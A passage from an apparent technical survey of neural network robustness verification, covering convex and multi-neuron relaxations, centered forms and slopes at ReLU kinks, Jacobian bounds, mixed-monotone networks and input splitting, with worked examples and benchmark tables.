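The figures for the linear program come from the version that also solves a linear program for each hidden neuron. This version certified only slightly larger changes than Fast-Lin's fixed lines, and both certified less than half the exact value. For perturbations bounded in Euclidean length, the linear program certified changes about 50% larger than Fast-Lin did on both networks. On a network with two layers of 1,024 neurons, however, even a faster version of the linear program took 21 seconds per image, compared with 0.16 seconds for Fast-Lin.

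These networks are tiny, but Salman, Yang and colleagues confirmed the pattern on larger ones in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019). They showed that a single framework covers the verifiers that relax each neuron separately, including those based on dual problems, and that the linear program gives the best bound within it. Solving these linear programs for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks took more than 22 CPU-years, yet most of the gap remained between the perturbations that verifiers could certify and those for which attacks succeeded. Part of that gap may be due to weak attacks, but the experiment shows that better slopes alone would not have closed it.

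Later work studies whether a different network for the same function would avoid the problem. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, show that with tighter relaxations, more functions of one variable have a network that the verifier can analyze exactly. For several variables, however, no ReLU network for a function such as max(a, b) gives exact bounds on every box, even with the triangle relaxation. For example, max(a, b) can be written as ReLU(a − b) + b. For a and b in [0, 1], the chord gives the upper bound (a − b + 1)/2 + b, which reaches 1.5, while the true maximum is 1.

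### Relaxing several neurons together

To go beyond the triangles, a verifier has to use information about how neurons depend on each other. In the example network, the sum of the two chord bounds is

h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 + x₁.

The true output satisfies a stronger inequality, h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 + x₁. The left side is a convex function of the inputs and equals the affine function 1 + x₁ at all four corners of the box, so it cannot exceed 1 + x₁ anywhere in the box. This gives y ≤ 2, and combining it with h₁ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ 0 gives the exact range [0, 2]. Multi-neuron methods such as PRIMA search for joint inequalities of this kind over small groups of neurons.

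Another approach, by Anderson and colleagues, still treats one ReLU at a time but relaxes it together with the affine map before it. This gives h₁ ≤ 1 + x₁ and h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ for the first hidden neuron, and h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂ for the second. Adding the two bounds that contain x₂ gives y ≤ 2 again. The triangle loses this information because it uses only the range of x₁ + x₂, not the separate ranges of x₁ and x₂. However, the number of such inequalities grows exponentially with the number of inputs to the neuron, so practical methods add only a few.

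Zonotopes offer a third source of joint information. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* combines them with Lagrangian decomposition, a dual method that makes two copies of each layer's activations. The method drops the requirement that the copies be equal and adds their difference, weighted by multipliers, to the objective. The minimization then separates into one small problem for each layer. For the true activations, the copies are equal and the added terms are zero, so any multipliers give a sound lower bound. The method adjusts the multipliers by gradient ascent.

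Each small problem also needs a bounded set of possible pre-activations. Earlier versions used boxes, which let every neuron vary independently and cannot improve on the linear program. The 2022 paper uses DeepZ's zonotopes instead. Each small problem then requires minimizing a linear function of z and ReLU(z) over a zonotope, which is NP-hard in general, so the paper groups the neurons into pairs and keeps only the correlations within each pair.

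For a pair, the zonotope is a polygon, and the minimum must lie at a vertex, at a point where the boundary crosses an axis, or at the origin. The algorithm finds these points in little more than linear time by sorting the noise symbols by slope. In the example network, the polygon is the square with vertices (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). At these four points and the origin, the sum of the two ReLUs is 0 or 2, so the method gives the exact range [0, 2].

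Finally, the method merges pairs in the last layers into groups of up to 20 neurons and solves each group's problem with an integer programming solver. This tightens the bounds considerably, but such solvers do not benefit from graphics processors.

The table gives the percentage of MNIST images verified in the paper's comparison.

| Network and pixel change | CROWN | Lagrangian, boxes | Lagrangian, zonotopes | PRIMA | β-CROWN |
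|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers of 100, 0.026 | 16.0 | 19.8 | 28.5 | 51.0 | 69.9 |
| 8 layers of 100, 0.026 | 18.2 | 19.1 | 21.8 | 42.8 | 62.0 |
| 5 layers of 200, 0.015 | 29.2 | 33.2 | 41.8 | 69.0 | 77.4 |
| 8 layers of 200, 0.015 | 25.9 | 27.4 | 29.7 | 62.4 | 73.5 |
| Small convolutional, 0.12 | 15.8 | 16.6 | 52.6 | 59.8 | 72.7 |

PRIMA verified at least twice as many images as CROWN on every network, so joint inequalities recover much of what the triangles lose. But they are slow to compute. PRIMA took 42 to 395 seconds per image, while CROWN took 1 to 6. Zonotopes helped the Lagrangian method most on the convolutional network and only slightly on the two eight-layer networks. The times are a rough guide at best, since the figures for CROWN, PRIMA and β-CROWN appear to come from earlier publications.

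β-CROWN verified the most images on every network, and in less time than PRIMA. It relaxes each neuron separately, as CROWN does, but also splits unstable neurons into their two linear cases. Each split creates new problems to bound, so β-CROWN depends on being able to compute a single output bound quickly.

Joint inequalities also have a theoretical limit. Mao, Zhang and Vechev prove in *On the Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations* that even the best relaxation over a fixed number of neurons and layers is inexact for some ReLU networks. The relaxation can become exact if the verifier splits the input set into suitable convex pieces, or if we add certain neurons to the network without changing the function it computes.

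Separate linear bounds are the leading design among current verifiers. α,β-CROWN, which combines tuned slopes with neuron splitting, won the annual competition in 2025 and 2026, ahead of the zonotope tools PyRAT and CORA. These wins don't measure the effect of the bounds alone, because the tools also differ in how they split problems and use graphics processors. If the upper and lower lines were parallel, separate bounds and zonotopes would give identical intervals, so any advantage in the bounds themselves must come from being free to choose the lower slopes and from needing little computation to recompute a single bound.

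## Bounding the output through derivatives and slopes

Affine forms and linear bounds follow a set of inputs through the network. Centered forms instead start from a single input c and bound how fast the output can change around it. They have second-order accuracy for smooth functions but lose it at the kinks of a ReLU network. The derivative bounds are still useful, especially when they show that the output never decreases, or never increases, as one input grows.

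### The mean value form

Let f be a differentiable function on an interval X with midpoint c and width h. By the mean value theorem, every x in X satisfies f(x) = f(c) + f′(ξ)(x − c) for some ξ between c and x. We don't know ξ, but it lies in X. Any interval F′ that contains all the derivatives on X therefore gives

f(x) ∈ f(c) + F′ · (X − c).

This is the mean value form. If f has several inputs, each adds a term F′ᵢ · (Xᵢ − cᵢ), where F′ᵢ encloses the partial derivative over the whole box. A program can compute these enclosures by automatic differentiation, applying the chain rule operation by operation with intervals in place of numbers.

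*The Centered Form and the Mean Value Form* (Alefeld, 1984) uses x³ − 3x² + 3x on [0.9, 1.1] as an example. The function equals 1 at x = 1, and its derivative, 3(x − 1)², lies in [0, 0.03], so the mean value form is 1 ± 0.1 · 0.03. The table compares the mean value form with plain interval evaluation on this interval and on a much wider one.

| | x in [0.9, 1.1] | x in [−2, 4] |
|---|---|---|
| True range | [0.999, 1.001] | [−26, 28] |
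| Plain intervals | [−0.201, 2.201] | [−62, 76] |
| Mean value form | [0.997, 1.003] | [−80, 82] |

The quadratic property follows from comparing widths. Let D be the largest and d the smallest absolute value in F′. Since X − c runs from −h/2 to h/2, the computed range has width h·D. The true range has width at least h·d. If F′ excludes zero, this holds because the function is monotone and changes by at least h·d between the endpoints. If F′ contains zero, it holds trivially because d = 0. The excess width is therefore at most h(D − d), and D − d is at most the width of F′. For a smooth function, the width of F′ usually shrinks in proportion to h, so the excess shrinks in proportion to h².

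We can also use D and d to check how tight a single computed range is. If the derivatives lie between 2 and 2.2, for example, the range is at most 10% too wide. Neumaier notes that a centered form provides this check with hardly any extra computation.

The wide interval in the table shows why Neumaier warns against centered forms on large boxes. The function is almost flat near x = 1, and its derivative reaches 27 only at the two ends. But the mean value form multiplies this largest derivative by the whole distance from the center, in both directions. Taylor models, the higher-degree counterparts of centered forms, have the same weakness.

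Alefeld proved that a centered form around the midpoint can give the true range only if the function takes its largest and smallest values at the endpoints and nowhere else. The computed width is h·D, and the function changes by at most D per unit of distance. It can therefore change by h·D only between points that are h apart, and the endpoints are the only such points. An unstable ReLU never satisfies this condition, because it takes its smallest value, zero, everywhere from l to 0. A centered form around the midpoint therefore cannot give its exact range, although plain interval arithmetic does.

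### Slopes around a fixed center

The derivative enclosure covers the change between any two points in the box, but a centered form uses only the change from c. An interval slope S encloses the quotients (f(x) − f(c)) / (x − c) for the chosen c. Each quotient is the average derivative between c and x, so the quotients lie within the range of the derivative over the box. For the function above and c = 1, the quotient is (x − 1)², a third of the derivative. Replacing F′ with this slope interval gives the true range on both intervals in the table.

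Rump (1996), in *Expansion and Estimation of the Range of Nonlinear Functions*, describes how a program can compute slopes automatically. For every intermediate quantity it stores the value at the center, the range and a slope enclosure. Sums are easy, since the slopes simply add. For a product, we write

f(x)g(x) − f(c)g(c) = (f(x) − f(c)) · g(x) + f(c) · (g(x) − g(c)),

and divide by x − c. If G is the range of g, the slope enclosure is therefore S_f · G + f(c) · S_g. The ordinary product rule for derivatives would need the range of f in the second term, where a single number is enough here.

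Rump gives a sharper rule for convex functions. When g is convex, the quotient (g(y) − g(c)) / (y − c) grows with y, so its values at the two ends of the range give the exact slope interval. The rule needs no derivative, so it also works for |x|, which is Rump's example, and for ReLU. For e^(x²), with x in [0.5, 1.5] and center 1, the derivatives lie in [1.284, 28.46]. Earlier slope rules gave [1.926, 23.72], and the convex rule gives [2.869, 13.54]. The centered form with the convex rule has the range [−4.05, 9.49], compared with [−11.5, 16.9] for the mean value form. The upper bound of 9.49 is exact, but the true lower bound is 1.28.

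On wide boxes, slope forms can still give looser bounds than interval evaluation. For eˣ on [0, 4], the slope form around 2 gives [−39.8, 54.6], while interval evaluation gives the true range, [1, 54.6].

With several inputs, slopes are no longer unique, so a method has to choose among them. *Slope Intervals, Generalized Gradients, Semigradients, Slant Derivatives, and Csets* (Muñoz and Kearfott, 2003) gives the example x₁x₂ around (1, 1), for which both (1, x₁) and (x₂, 1) are valid slopes. Rump changes one input at a time from its center to its full range and stores the range after each change. On a test function with two inputs, each known to within 30%, derivatives and ordinary slopes both gave the range [−3.02, 3.95]. Rump's scheme gave [−1.36, 1.36] without the convex rule and [−0.76, 0.76] with it, using about twice the computation and storage of ordinary slopes.

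### Derivatives and slopes at a kink

A function with a kink has no derivative there, but the mean value form doesn't strictly need one. It needs an interval A such that, for any two points x and x′ in the box, f(x) − f(x′) = a(x − x′) for some a in A. Kearfott, in *Treating Non-Smooth Functions as Smooth Functions in Global Optimization*, gives rules that produce such intervals:

- For |x|, the interval is −1 if x is negative on the whole box, 1 if x is positive there, and [−1, 1] otherwise.
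- For max(a, b), the derivative with respect to a is 1 if a is always larger than b, 0 if a is always smaller, and [0, 1] otherwise.

For ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), a stable neuron has derivative 0 or 1, and an unstable one has a derivative enclosed by the interval [0, 1]. Kearfott bounds the slopes of |x| using the difference quotients at the two ends of the range, as in Rump's rule for convex functions.

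Kearfott also has a less precise rule for general branches, which takes the smallest interval containing the results of both branches. If |x| is treated as a branch between −x and x, this rule gives the range [−2, 2] on [−1, 2] instead of [0, 2]. On the same interval, it would give [−1, 2] for a ReLU treated as a branch between 0 and z, so a separate rule for ReLU is useful.

The rules are sound, but they do not preserve the quadratic property. Kearfott states that the mean value form based on them is in general not of second order, and a single ReLU is enough to show this. On [−h/2, h/2] its derivative interval is [0, 1], so the mean value form around 0 is

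0 + [0, 1] · [−h/2, h/2] = [−h/2, h/2].

This has width h, while the true range, [0, h/2], has width h/2, so the excess, h/2, shrinks only linearly in h. In the bound h(D − d) from above, D − d stays at 1 however small the box becomes. Slopes around 0 don't help, because ReLU(x)/x is 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x, so the slope interval is again [0, 1].

Slopes improve the result if the center lies away from the kink. For example, the function ReLU(x) − x on [−1, 3] is zero at the center, x = 1. Its derivatives lie in [−1, 0] and x − 1 lies in [−2, 2], so the mean value form gives [−2, 2]. The slope of ReLU between 1 and −1 is (0 − 1)/(−1 − 1) = 1/2, and between 1 and 3 it is 1. The slopes of ReLU(x) − x therefore lie in [−1/2, 0], which halves the range to [−1, 1]. Affine arithmetic, with x = 1 + 2ε₁, represents the function as 0.125 − 0.5ε₁ + 0.375ε₂.

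| Method | Range of ReLU(x) − x on [−1, 3] |
|---|---|
| Plain intervals | [−3, 4] |
| Mean value form | [−2, 2] |
| Slopes | [−1, 1] |
| Affine arithmetic | [−0.75, 1] |
| True range | [0, 1] |

The negative part of the slope result comes from points to the right of the center, where the function is zero. Computing separate slope intervals for x < 1 and x > 1 would give [−1/2, 0] and 0, and the union of the two resulting ranges would be exact.

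Slopes can give tighter bounds than derivatives even in the limit of small boxes. Muñoz and Kearfott compare the limiting slopes at a point with Clarke's generalized gradient, which replaces the derivative at a kink. The generalized gradient is the smallest convex set that contains all limits of derivatives at nearby points where the function is differentiable. For ReLU at zero, it is [0, 1]. They prove that, for functions of one variable with bounded slopes, the limiting slopes lie within the generalized gradient. They also construct a zigzag function with derivatives of ±1 and infinitely many kinks near zero. Its slopes around zero tend to [−1/3, 1/3], while its generalized gradient there is [−1, 1].

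A ReLU network with one input has finitely many kinks, so it is linear on each side of any point, close enough to that point. The interval between the left and right slopes is the whole generalized gradient there, so using slopes instead of derivatives cannot restore second-order convergence. On a box that contains many kinks, the range of slopes can still be far narrower than the range of derivatives, because steep rises and falls average out in the slopes.

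In a network, the chain rule loosens the bounds further. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its derivative is 1 everywhere. Kearfott's rules bound this derivative by [0, 1] + [0, 1] = [0, 2] on every interval around zero because they treat the two ReLUs as unrelated, which is the dependency problem again, now in the derivatives. For functions with several outputs, the generalized Jacobian takes the place of the derivative, and the intervals a verifier computes generally contain much more than the generalized Jacobian.

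Even so, a derivative interval can be useful at a kink if it excludes zero. Kearfott demonstrates this with the interval Newton method, which narrows down where a function is zero. If f(x) = 0, then x must lie in c − f(c)/S, where S encloses the slopes around c. The test function |x² − x| − 2x + 2 has both a zero and a kink at x = 1, where its derivative jumps from −3 to −1. Starting from [0.7, 1.1], the method gives [0.997, 1.1] after one step and [0.999999, 1.0003] after six. Each step reduces the width to roughly a third. The method converges more slowly here than on smooth functions, where convergence is quadratic, but it still locates the zero and proves that it exists.

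### The example network and the monotonicity test

Let s₁ and s₂ be the derivatives of the two ReLUs in the example network, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on [−1, 1]². Both neurons are unstable, so each derivative is only known to lie in [0, 1]. By the chain rule,

∂y/∂x₁ = s₁ + s₂ ∈ [0, 2] and ∂y/∂x₂ = s₁ − s₂ ∈ [−1, 1].

The output at the origin is 0. The mean value form is therefore

[0, 2] · [−1, 1] + [−1, 1] · [−1, 1] = [−3, 3].

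This is 6 wide, whereas plain intervals give [0, 4] and the true range is [0, 2]. The three widths keep the same proportions on smaller boxes around the origin, since they are 3h, 2h and h when both inputs lie in [−h/2, h/2]. Slopes around the origin give the same result as derivatives because the center lies on the kinks of both neurons.

The intersection of the two ranges is [0, 3], which is tighter than either range alone. Rump's scheme would also find this range, because it intersects the interval result with the centered form after every operation.

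The monotonicity test makes better use of the same derivatives. The interval [0, 2] for ∂y/∂x₁ contains no negative number, so y never decreases as x₁ increases. The smallest output therefore occurs at x₁ = −1 and the largest at x₁ = 1.

- At x₁ = −1, the pre-activations −1 + x₂ and −1 − x₂ are at most 0, so y = 0.
- At x₁ = 1, the pre-activations 1 + x₂ and 1 − x₂ are at least 0, so y = (1 + x₂) + (1 − x₂) = 2.

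The result is [0, 2], the exact range. The second evaluation must track x₂, as affine forms do, because plain intervals would again return [0, 4] at x₁ = 1.

The mean value form fails here because it multiplies the derivative interval [0, 2] by distances of both signs, which loses the fact that y never decreases as x₁ increases. The monotonicity test uses only the sign of the derivative, so it can fix x₁. It cannot fix x₂, whose derivative interval contains values of both signs, but fixing x₁ makes both neurons stable, after which x₂ causes no difficulty.

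ReluVal, a verifier by Wang and colleagues that also propagates linear bounds, uses this test. It encloses the gradient over the box with interval arithmetic. If the derivative with respect to an input keeps its sign, ReluVal evaluates only the two ends of that input's range. The test applies more often when a verifier can enclose the gradient of a deep network more tightly.

### Bounding the Jacobian of a deep network

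For a network with H layers, the Jacobian, the matrix of all partial derivatives of the outputs, is the product

W_H · Σ_{H−1} · W_{H−1} · … · Σ₁ · W₁.

The W's are the weight matrices, and each Σ is a diagonal matrix with the derivatives of one layer's activations. In a ReLU network, its entries are 0 or 1 for stable neurons and unknown numbers in [0, 1] for unstable ones. A verifier first bounds all pre-activations, for example with CROWN, to find out which neurons are unstable.

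Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018), in *RecurJac*, describe two ways of bounding this product. Fast-Lip, which came from the group behind Fast-Lin, works layer by layer and carries an interval for each entry. That loses the connections between entries. Consider

ReLU(ReLU(x₁ + 2) − ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂) − 2), with x₁ in [0, 1] and x₂ in [0, 2].

The three inner neurons are stable, and the outer one receives x₂ − 1, so it is unstable. The output does not depend on x₁. If s is the unknown derivative of the outer ReLU, the derivative of the output is s with respect to the first inner neuron and −s with respect to the second. Bounding these separately by [0, 1] and [−1, 0] and multiplying backward layer by layer gives only [−1, 1] for the derivative with respect to x₁.

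RecurJac uses the signs of these entries. Suppose we know that a neuron's effect on the output is nonnegative, and we want an upper bound on the output's derivative with respect to some earlier quantity. We can replace the neuron's own unknown derivative with its largest possible value if the weight between that quantity and the neuron is positive, or its smallest if the weight is negative. With these values fixed, the algorithm multiplies the weight matrices on either side of them into one, which leaves the same problem for a network with one fewer layer. It treats neurons whose effect has an unknown sign separately, using worst-case intervals.

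In the example, the effects s and −s have known signs, so RecurJac merges the layers before bounding s. The derivative with respect to x₁ becomes s · (1 − 1) = 0, which is exact. The recursion takes at most H times as much computation as Fast-Lip. RecurJac cannot always be exact, because finding the largest sum of absolute partial derivatives is NP-complete even for one hidden layer.

A Jacobian enclosure gives a local Lipschitz constant L, a bound on how much the output can change per unit of input change within the region. If the margin between two classes is m at the original image and has Lipschitz constant L, no change smaller than m/L that stays within the region can reverse their order. For a box with the same radius ε for every input, this method gives the same bound on the output change as the mean value form, which is ε times the sum of the largest absolute partial derivatives.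 In the example network, that sum is 2 + 1 = 3. The smallest valid constant is 2, because the gradient is (2, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) or (0, 0) on the four linear pieces, and the absolute values of its entries sum to at most 2.

Zhang and colleagues also have a refinement that comes close to using slopes. The Lipschitz constant L(t) of a small region with radius t around the center is usually smaller than that of the full region with radius R. They prove that the output changes by at most

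∫₀ᴿ L(t) dt,

which is never more than L(R) · R. For ReLU(x) − x around 1, the function is constant up to t = 1, so L(t) is 0 there, and it is 1 for t between 1 and 2. The integral is 1, which gives the range [−1, 1], just as slopes did. In their experiments they bounded the integral by evaluating L at 30 radii.

The table gives the average pixel change that each method certified on 100 MNIST images, with the second most likely class as the target. Each hidden layer has 1,024 neurons. The adversarial training used pixel changes of up to 0.3.

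| Network and training | Fast-Lip | RecurJac |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, ordinary | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| 3 layers, adversarial | 0.096 | 0.116 |
| 4 layers, ordinary | 0.016 | 0.021 |
| 4 layers, adversarial | 0.042 | 0.074 |

RecurJac's advantage was largest on the four-layer adversarial network, where it certified changes 74% larger. But Zhang and colleagues compared their method only with others based on Lipschitz constants, so these figures don't show whether it performs as well as linear bounds. On a ten-layer CIFAR-10 network, computing one constant took 10.5 seconds on a single processor core. Versions that start from the first layer instead of the last were sometimes slightly tighter but took hours, because an image classifier has far more inputs than outputs.

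Another of their experiments indicates how large a region the monotonicity test can work on. They trained networks of 2 to 10 layers on MNIST, with 20 neurons per hidden layer and leaky ReLUs, which have a small positive slope below zero. For 500 images of the digit 1, they looked for the largest region in which at least one pixel's derivative provably keeps its sign. They wanted to exclude points with a zero gradient, but the monotonicity test can fix a pixel under the same condition. The condition held on the entire input space with two layers, and the region shrank steadily as the number of layers increased. Fixing one of 784 pixels would also gain little, so the test is more promising for networks with few inputs.

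Later work extended linear bounds to the Jacobian. According to *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (Gründler, Maibaum and Petersen, 2026), Shi and colleagues generalized RecurJac in 2022 by treating the chain rule as a computation graph and propagating linear bounds through it. For ReLU networks, these bounds apply to the generalized Jacobian, and a verifier can compute them with techniques such as back-substitution.

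### Networks that are monotone by construction

If sign information fades with depth, we can instead choose a network for which we know the signs in advance. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, build each network as a difference, Φ = Φ₊ − Φ₋. Both parts use the absolute values of their weights and nondecreasing activations, so neither can decrease when an input grows. For a box with lower corner a and upper corner b, the output must lie in

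[Φ₊(a) − Φ₋(b), Φ₊(b) − Φ₋(a)].

This takes two evaluations of the network, whatever its depth and number of inputs. Interval bound propagation returns the same range because, with nonnegative weights, it adds no excess within either part, and all the excess comes from the final subtraction.

The width of the enclosure depends on how we divide the function into two parts. The function 1 − |x − 1| on [0, 2] has the true range [0, 1]. With Φ₊ = x and Φ₋ = 2·ReLU(x − 1), the enclosure is [−2, 2]. With Φ₊ = min(x, 1) and Φ₋ = ReLU(x − 1), it is [−1, 1]. No division gives a narrower enclosure, because the paper proves that the width is never below the function's total variation. This is the largest sum of rises and falls along a path on which no input decreases. Here the function rises by 1 and then falls by 1, so its total variation is 2, although its range is only 1 wide.

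We can calculate the same limit for the example network. Let h = min(x₂, 0) and g = y + h, so that y = g − h. Both functions are nondecreasing, since y falls as x₂ grows only where −x₂ ≥ |x₁|, and h rises there at the same rate. The corners (−1, −1) and (1, 1) then give the enclosure [−1, 3]. No enclosure of this kind can be narrower, because the output changes by 1 at each step of the path from (−1, −1) through (0, −1), (0, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 1), a total variation of 4. The enclosure is therefore as wide as the plain interval result, while the monotonicity test found the exact range. The test uses the sign of the derivative in x₁ and leaves x₂ to another method, whereas the decomposition treats both inputs alike.

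However, training can change a network's total variation. Fingerhut and colleagues add the width of the enclosure, multiplied by a factor β, to the training loss, which needs only two extra evaluations per training step. On a model of a system of tanks, the enclosure was 1.88 times as wide as the sampled output range with β = 0 and matched it to three decimals with β = 0.01. The share of variance that the network explained fell only from 0.9999 to 0.9998, but with β = 1 it fell to 0.86.

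They also compared methods on eight-layer networks trained to reproduce a function of one variable. The first number in the table is the width of the enclosure divided by the width of the sampled output range.

| Method | Relative width | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Two evaluations | 1.05 | 0.21 |
| Interval bound propagation | 1.05 | 2.35 |
| CROWN | 1.26 | 53.8 |
| α-CROWN | 1.002 | 4,330 |

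Zonotopes, which the group ran in different software, gave a relative width of 1.44. The result depends strongly on depth. One comparison tested mixed-monotone networks against zonotopes on ordinary networks trained for the same task. With two layers, the mixed-monotone enclosures were 5.9 times as wide as the output range, while the zonotopes stayed within 8% of it. With eight layers, the mixed-monotone enclosures were 1.19 times as wide as the range and the zonotopes 1.38 times. For a function with 100 inputs, only two of which enter nonlinearly, the zonotope was 360 times as wide as the range and the mixed-monotone enclosure 1.17 times.

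Constraining the weights reduced accuracy only slightly in these tests, lowering the explained variance by at most 0.011. But all of the tests were regression problems with fairly simple functions, and none involved image classification. The approach also requires training a new network, so it cannot verify one that already exists.

### Control loops and function norms

Mixed monotonicity comes from the theory of dynamical systems, where it helps to bound the states a system can reach. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy*, apply a version of it to systems controlled by a neural network. They enclose the possible states in a box and compute how its faces move over time. A trajectory can leave the box only through a face, so to move the lower face of one coordinate, it is enough to bound that coordinate's rate of change with the coordinate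 fixed at its lower end. Like the monotonicity test, this fixes a variable, but it does not require the sign of a derivative to be known.

On each face, they use plain interval arithmetic for the physical system and CROWN's linear bounds for the network. Because CROWN bounds the controller's output linearly in terms of the state, they do not need the controller's Jacobian. Their test case is a vehicle with four state variables, steered by a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The network sets a new control every 0.25 seconds, and they bound the vehicle's path around an obstacle over 1.25 seconds.

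With a smooth activation such as tanh, the centered forms regain their advantage. Gründler and colleagues enclose the Jacobian with interval matrices, working from the last layer back to the first, and prove that the enclosure narrows as the box shrinks. If the intervals for the activation and its derivative narrow in proportion to the width of their input, the Jacobian enclosure also narrows in proportion to the width of the box. The mean value form of such a network is then of second order, by the argument at the start of this section.

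Their own goal is to bound integrals over the input domain, including norms that measure the size of a function together with its derivatives. These norms matter for networks that approximate solutions of differential equations, because the error of such a solution depends on its derivatives.

The AdaQuad algorithm bounds the integrand on each box of a partition. The error on a box is at most the width of this bound times the volume of the box. At each step, the algorithm selects boxes that together account for at least a fraction θ of the total error bound, and divides them finely enough to reduce their share to at most ρ times its previous value. The new total is at most 1 − θ(1 − ρ) times the old one. With θ and ρ both 1/2, each step removes at least a quarter of the error bound. The experiments cover functions of one and two variables.

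For ReLU networks, the convergence proof covers integrals of the output but not of its derivatives, because the proof for derivatives requires a differentiable activation. This may be a limit of the proof more than of the method. On a box that contains a kink, the derivative interval of the ReLU stays [0, 1] however small the box is, but such boxes usually fill a shrinking part of the domain as the partition becomes finer. On boxes without kinks, a ReLU network is easier to handle than a smooth one because it is linear and the algorithm can integrate it exactly. A box has no kinks if each neuron keeps the same state, active or inactive, at all corners. A box in d dimensions has 2^d corners, so this check is practical for differential equations in two or three dimensions but not for images.

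## Splitting the input or the neurons when the bounds are too wide

Each bound so far comes from one pass over the whole input box. When that pass returns "unknown", a verifier can split the problem into smaller ones, bound each of them, and split again wherever the bound is still too wide. This procedure, called branch and bound, comes from mathematical optimization. The verifier can split either the input box, as interval analysts have done since Moore, or the range of an unstable neuron at zero.

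### How many boxes a method needs

We return to x(10 − x) on [3, 5], where the true range is [21, 25]. If we cut the interval into k equal pieces of width h = 2/k and take the union of the interval results, we get [21 − 3h, 25 + 5h]. The excess width is 16/k, so we need 1,600 pieces to reduce it to 0.01. On the same pieces, the affine product rule gives [21, 25 + h²/2]. Its excess width is 2/k², so 15 pieces are enough.

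To keep the excess to at most δ with n inputs, a method of order s requires boxes about δ^(1/s) wide, so about 1/δ^(n/s) of them. Stolfi and de Figueiredo give on the order of 1/δⁿ evaluations for interval arithmetic and 1/δ^(n/2) for affine arithmetic. With five inputs and δ = 0.01, ignoring constants, interval arithmetic requires ten billion boxes and affine arithmetic requires a hundred thousand.

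They add that a program gets the full benefit only if it works with the affine forms themselves. To approximate the graph of a function, for instance, it should store a parallelogram for each piece, because a box around a rising piece of the graph is at least as tall as the rise. Simply replacing interval arithmetic with affine arithmetic helps less, but it may still reduce the number of evaluations by a factor of σⁿ, where n is the number of inputs and σ is the factor by which intervals overestimate the range. For σ = 5 and three inputs, the reduction is a factor of 125.

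Equal boxes are wasteful, since most of them may be easy. A program that minimizes a function f discards every box whose lower bound exceeds the best value found so far, and divides only the rest. Near a minimizer, though, boxes are hard to discard. Around a smooth minimum, f typically rises like cr² with the distance r, while the lower bound on a box of width h may be too low by Ch^s. Boxes can survive as long as cr² < Ch^s, and there are about

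(C/c)^(n/2) · h^(n(s/2 − 1))

of them. With a first-order method, this number grows as the boxes shrink. With a second-order method, it stays constant but is exponential in n, and only from order 3 does it fall. Neumaier calls this the cluster effect and credits the analysis to Kearfott and Du. For badly conditioned minimizers, the clusters persist even at order 3.

A verifier has an easier task than an optimizer because it only has to show that a margin stays above zero. If the true margin is at least m everywhere, the verifier finishes once Ch^s is below m. Clusters therefore form where the margin is close to zero. A ReLU network often rises linearly from an isolated minimum, so the condition for a box to survive becomes cr < Ch^s. A first-order method then leaves about (C/c)ⁿ boxes at every scale, much as a second-order method does on a smooth function.

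### How the error shrinks at a kink

On an interval of width h, the Chebyshev line for x² has an error of h²/8, wherever the interval lies. DeepZ's line for a ReLU has no error if the kink is outside the interval. If the kink divides the interval in the ratio t to 1 − t, the error is t(1 − t)h/2, which is at most h/8, when the kink is in the middle.

| Width h | x² | ReLU, kink in the middle | ReLU, kink outside |
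|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.00125 | 0.0125 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.0000125 | 0.00125 | 0 |

The approximation order of affine arithmetic falls from 2 to 1 on ReLU networks, as it did for the mean value form, because the order must also hold for boxes that meet a kink. But zonotopes are exact on a box that meets no kink. Their bounds for the first layer are exact and show that all its neurons are stable, so the layer is linear on the box. The same argument then applies to each later layer.

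The average error then depends on how many boxes contain a kink. The kink of a first-layer neuron lies on a hyperplane, which passes through only about kⁿ⁻¹ of kⁿ equal boxes. The share of affected boxes and the error in each both fall like 1/k, so the average error falls like 1/k², as it does for a smooth function. But a proof must hold in every box, and in the worst one the error falls only like 1/k.

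With one input, a single piece contains the kink, and repeated halving reduces the error to δ in about log₂(1/δ) steps. With n inputs, the kink lies along a hyperplane, and reaching an error of δ everywhere takes about 1/δ^(n−1) boxes along it, compared with about 1/δ^(n/2) boxes in the smooth case. Both counts are 1/δ for two inputs, but for five inputs the kink requires 1/δ^4 boxes instead of 1/δ^2.5.

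### Halving the inputs of the example network

On the full box, DeepZ's lines gave an output range of [−1, 3] for the example network, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Now suppose we cut the range of x₁ in half.

- For x₁ in [0, 1], both pre-activations lie in [−1, 2]. The line slope is 2/3 and μ is 1/3, so y = (4/3)x₁ + 2/3 + (ε₃ + ε₄)/3, with the range [0, 8/3].
- For x₁ in [−1, 0], both lie in [−2, 1]. The line slope is 1/3 and μ is again 1/3, so y = (2/3)x₁ + 2/3 + (ε₃ + ε₄)/3, with the range [−2/3, 4/3].

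The union is [−2/3, 8/3], which reduces the excess width from 2 to 4/3. Cutting x₂ instead gives [−1, 8/3] for each half, so the choice of input matters. According to Lemesle and colleagues, PyRAT chooses by multiplying each input's width by its coefficient in the output form. On the full box, the form is 1 + x₁ + 0.5ε₃ + 0.5ε₄, which does not contain x₂, so this rule selects x₁.

With x₁ split into four pieces, the union of the output bounds is [−0.4, 2.4]. As we split x₁ further, the upper bound approaches 2, but the lower bound never rises above −1/4, because near x₁ = −1/2 the unsplit input x₂ keeps both neurons unstable. Also running plain interval arithmetic raises the lower bound on y to 0.

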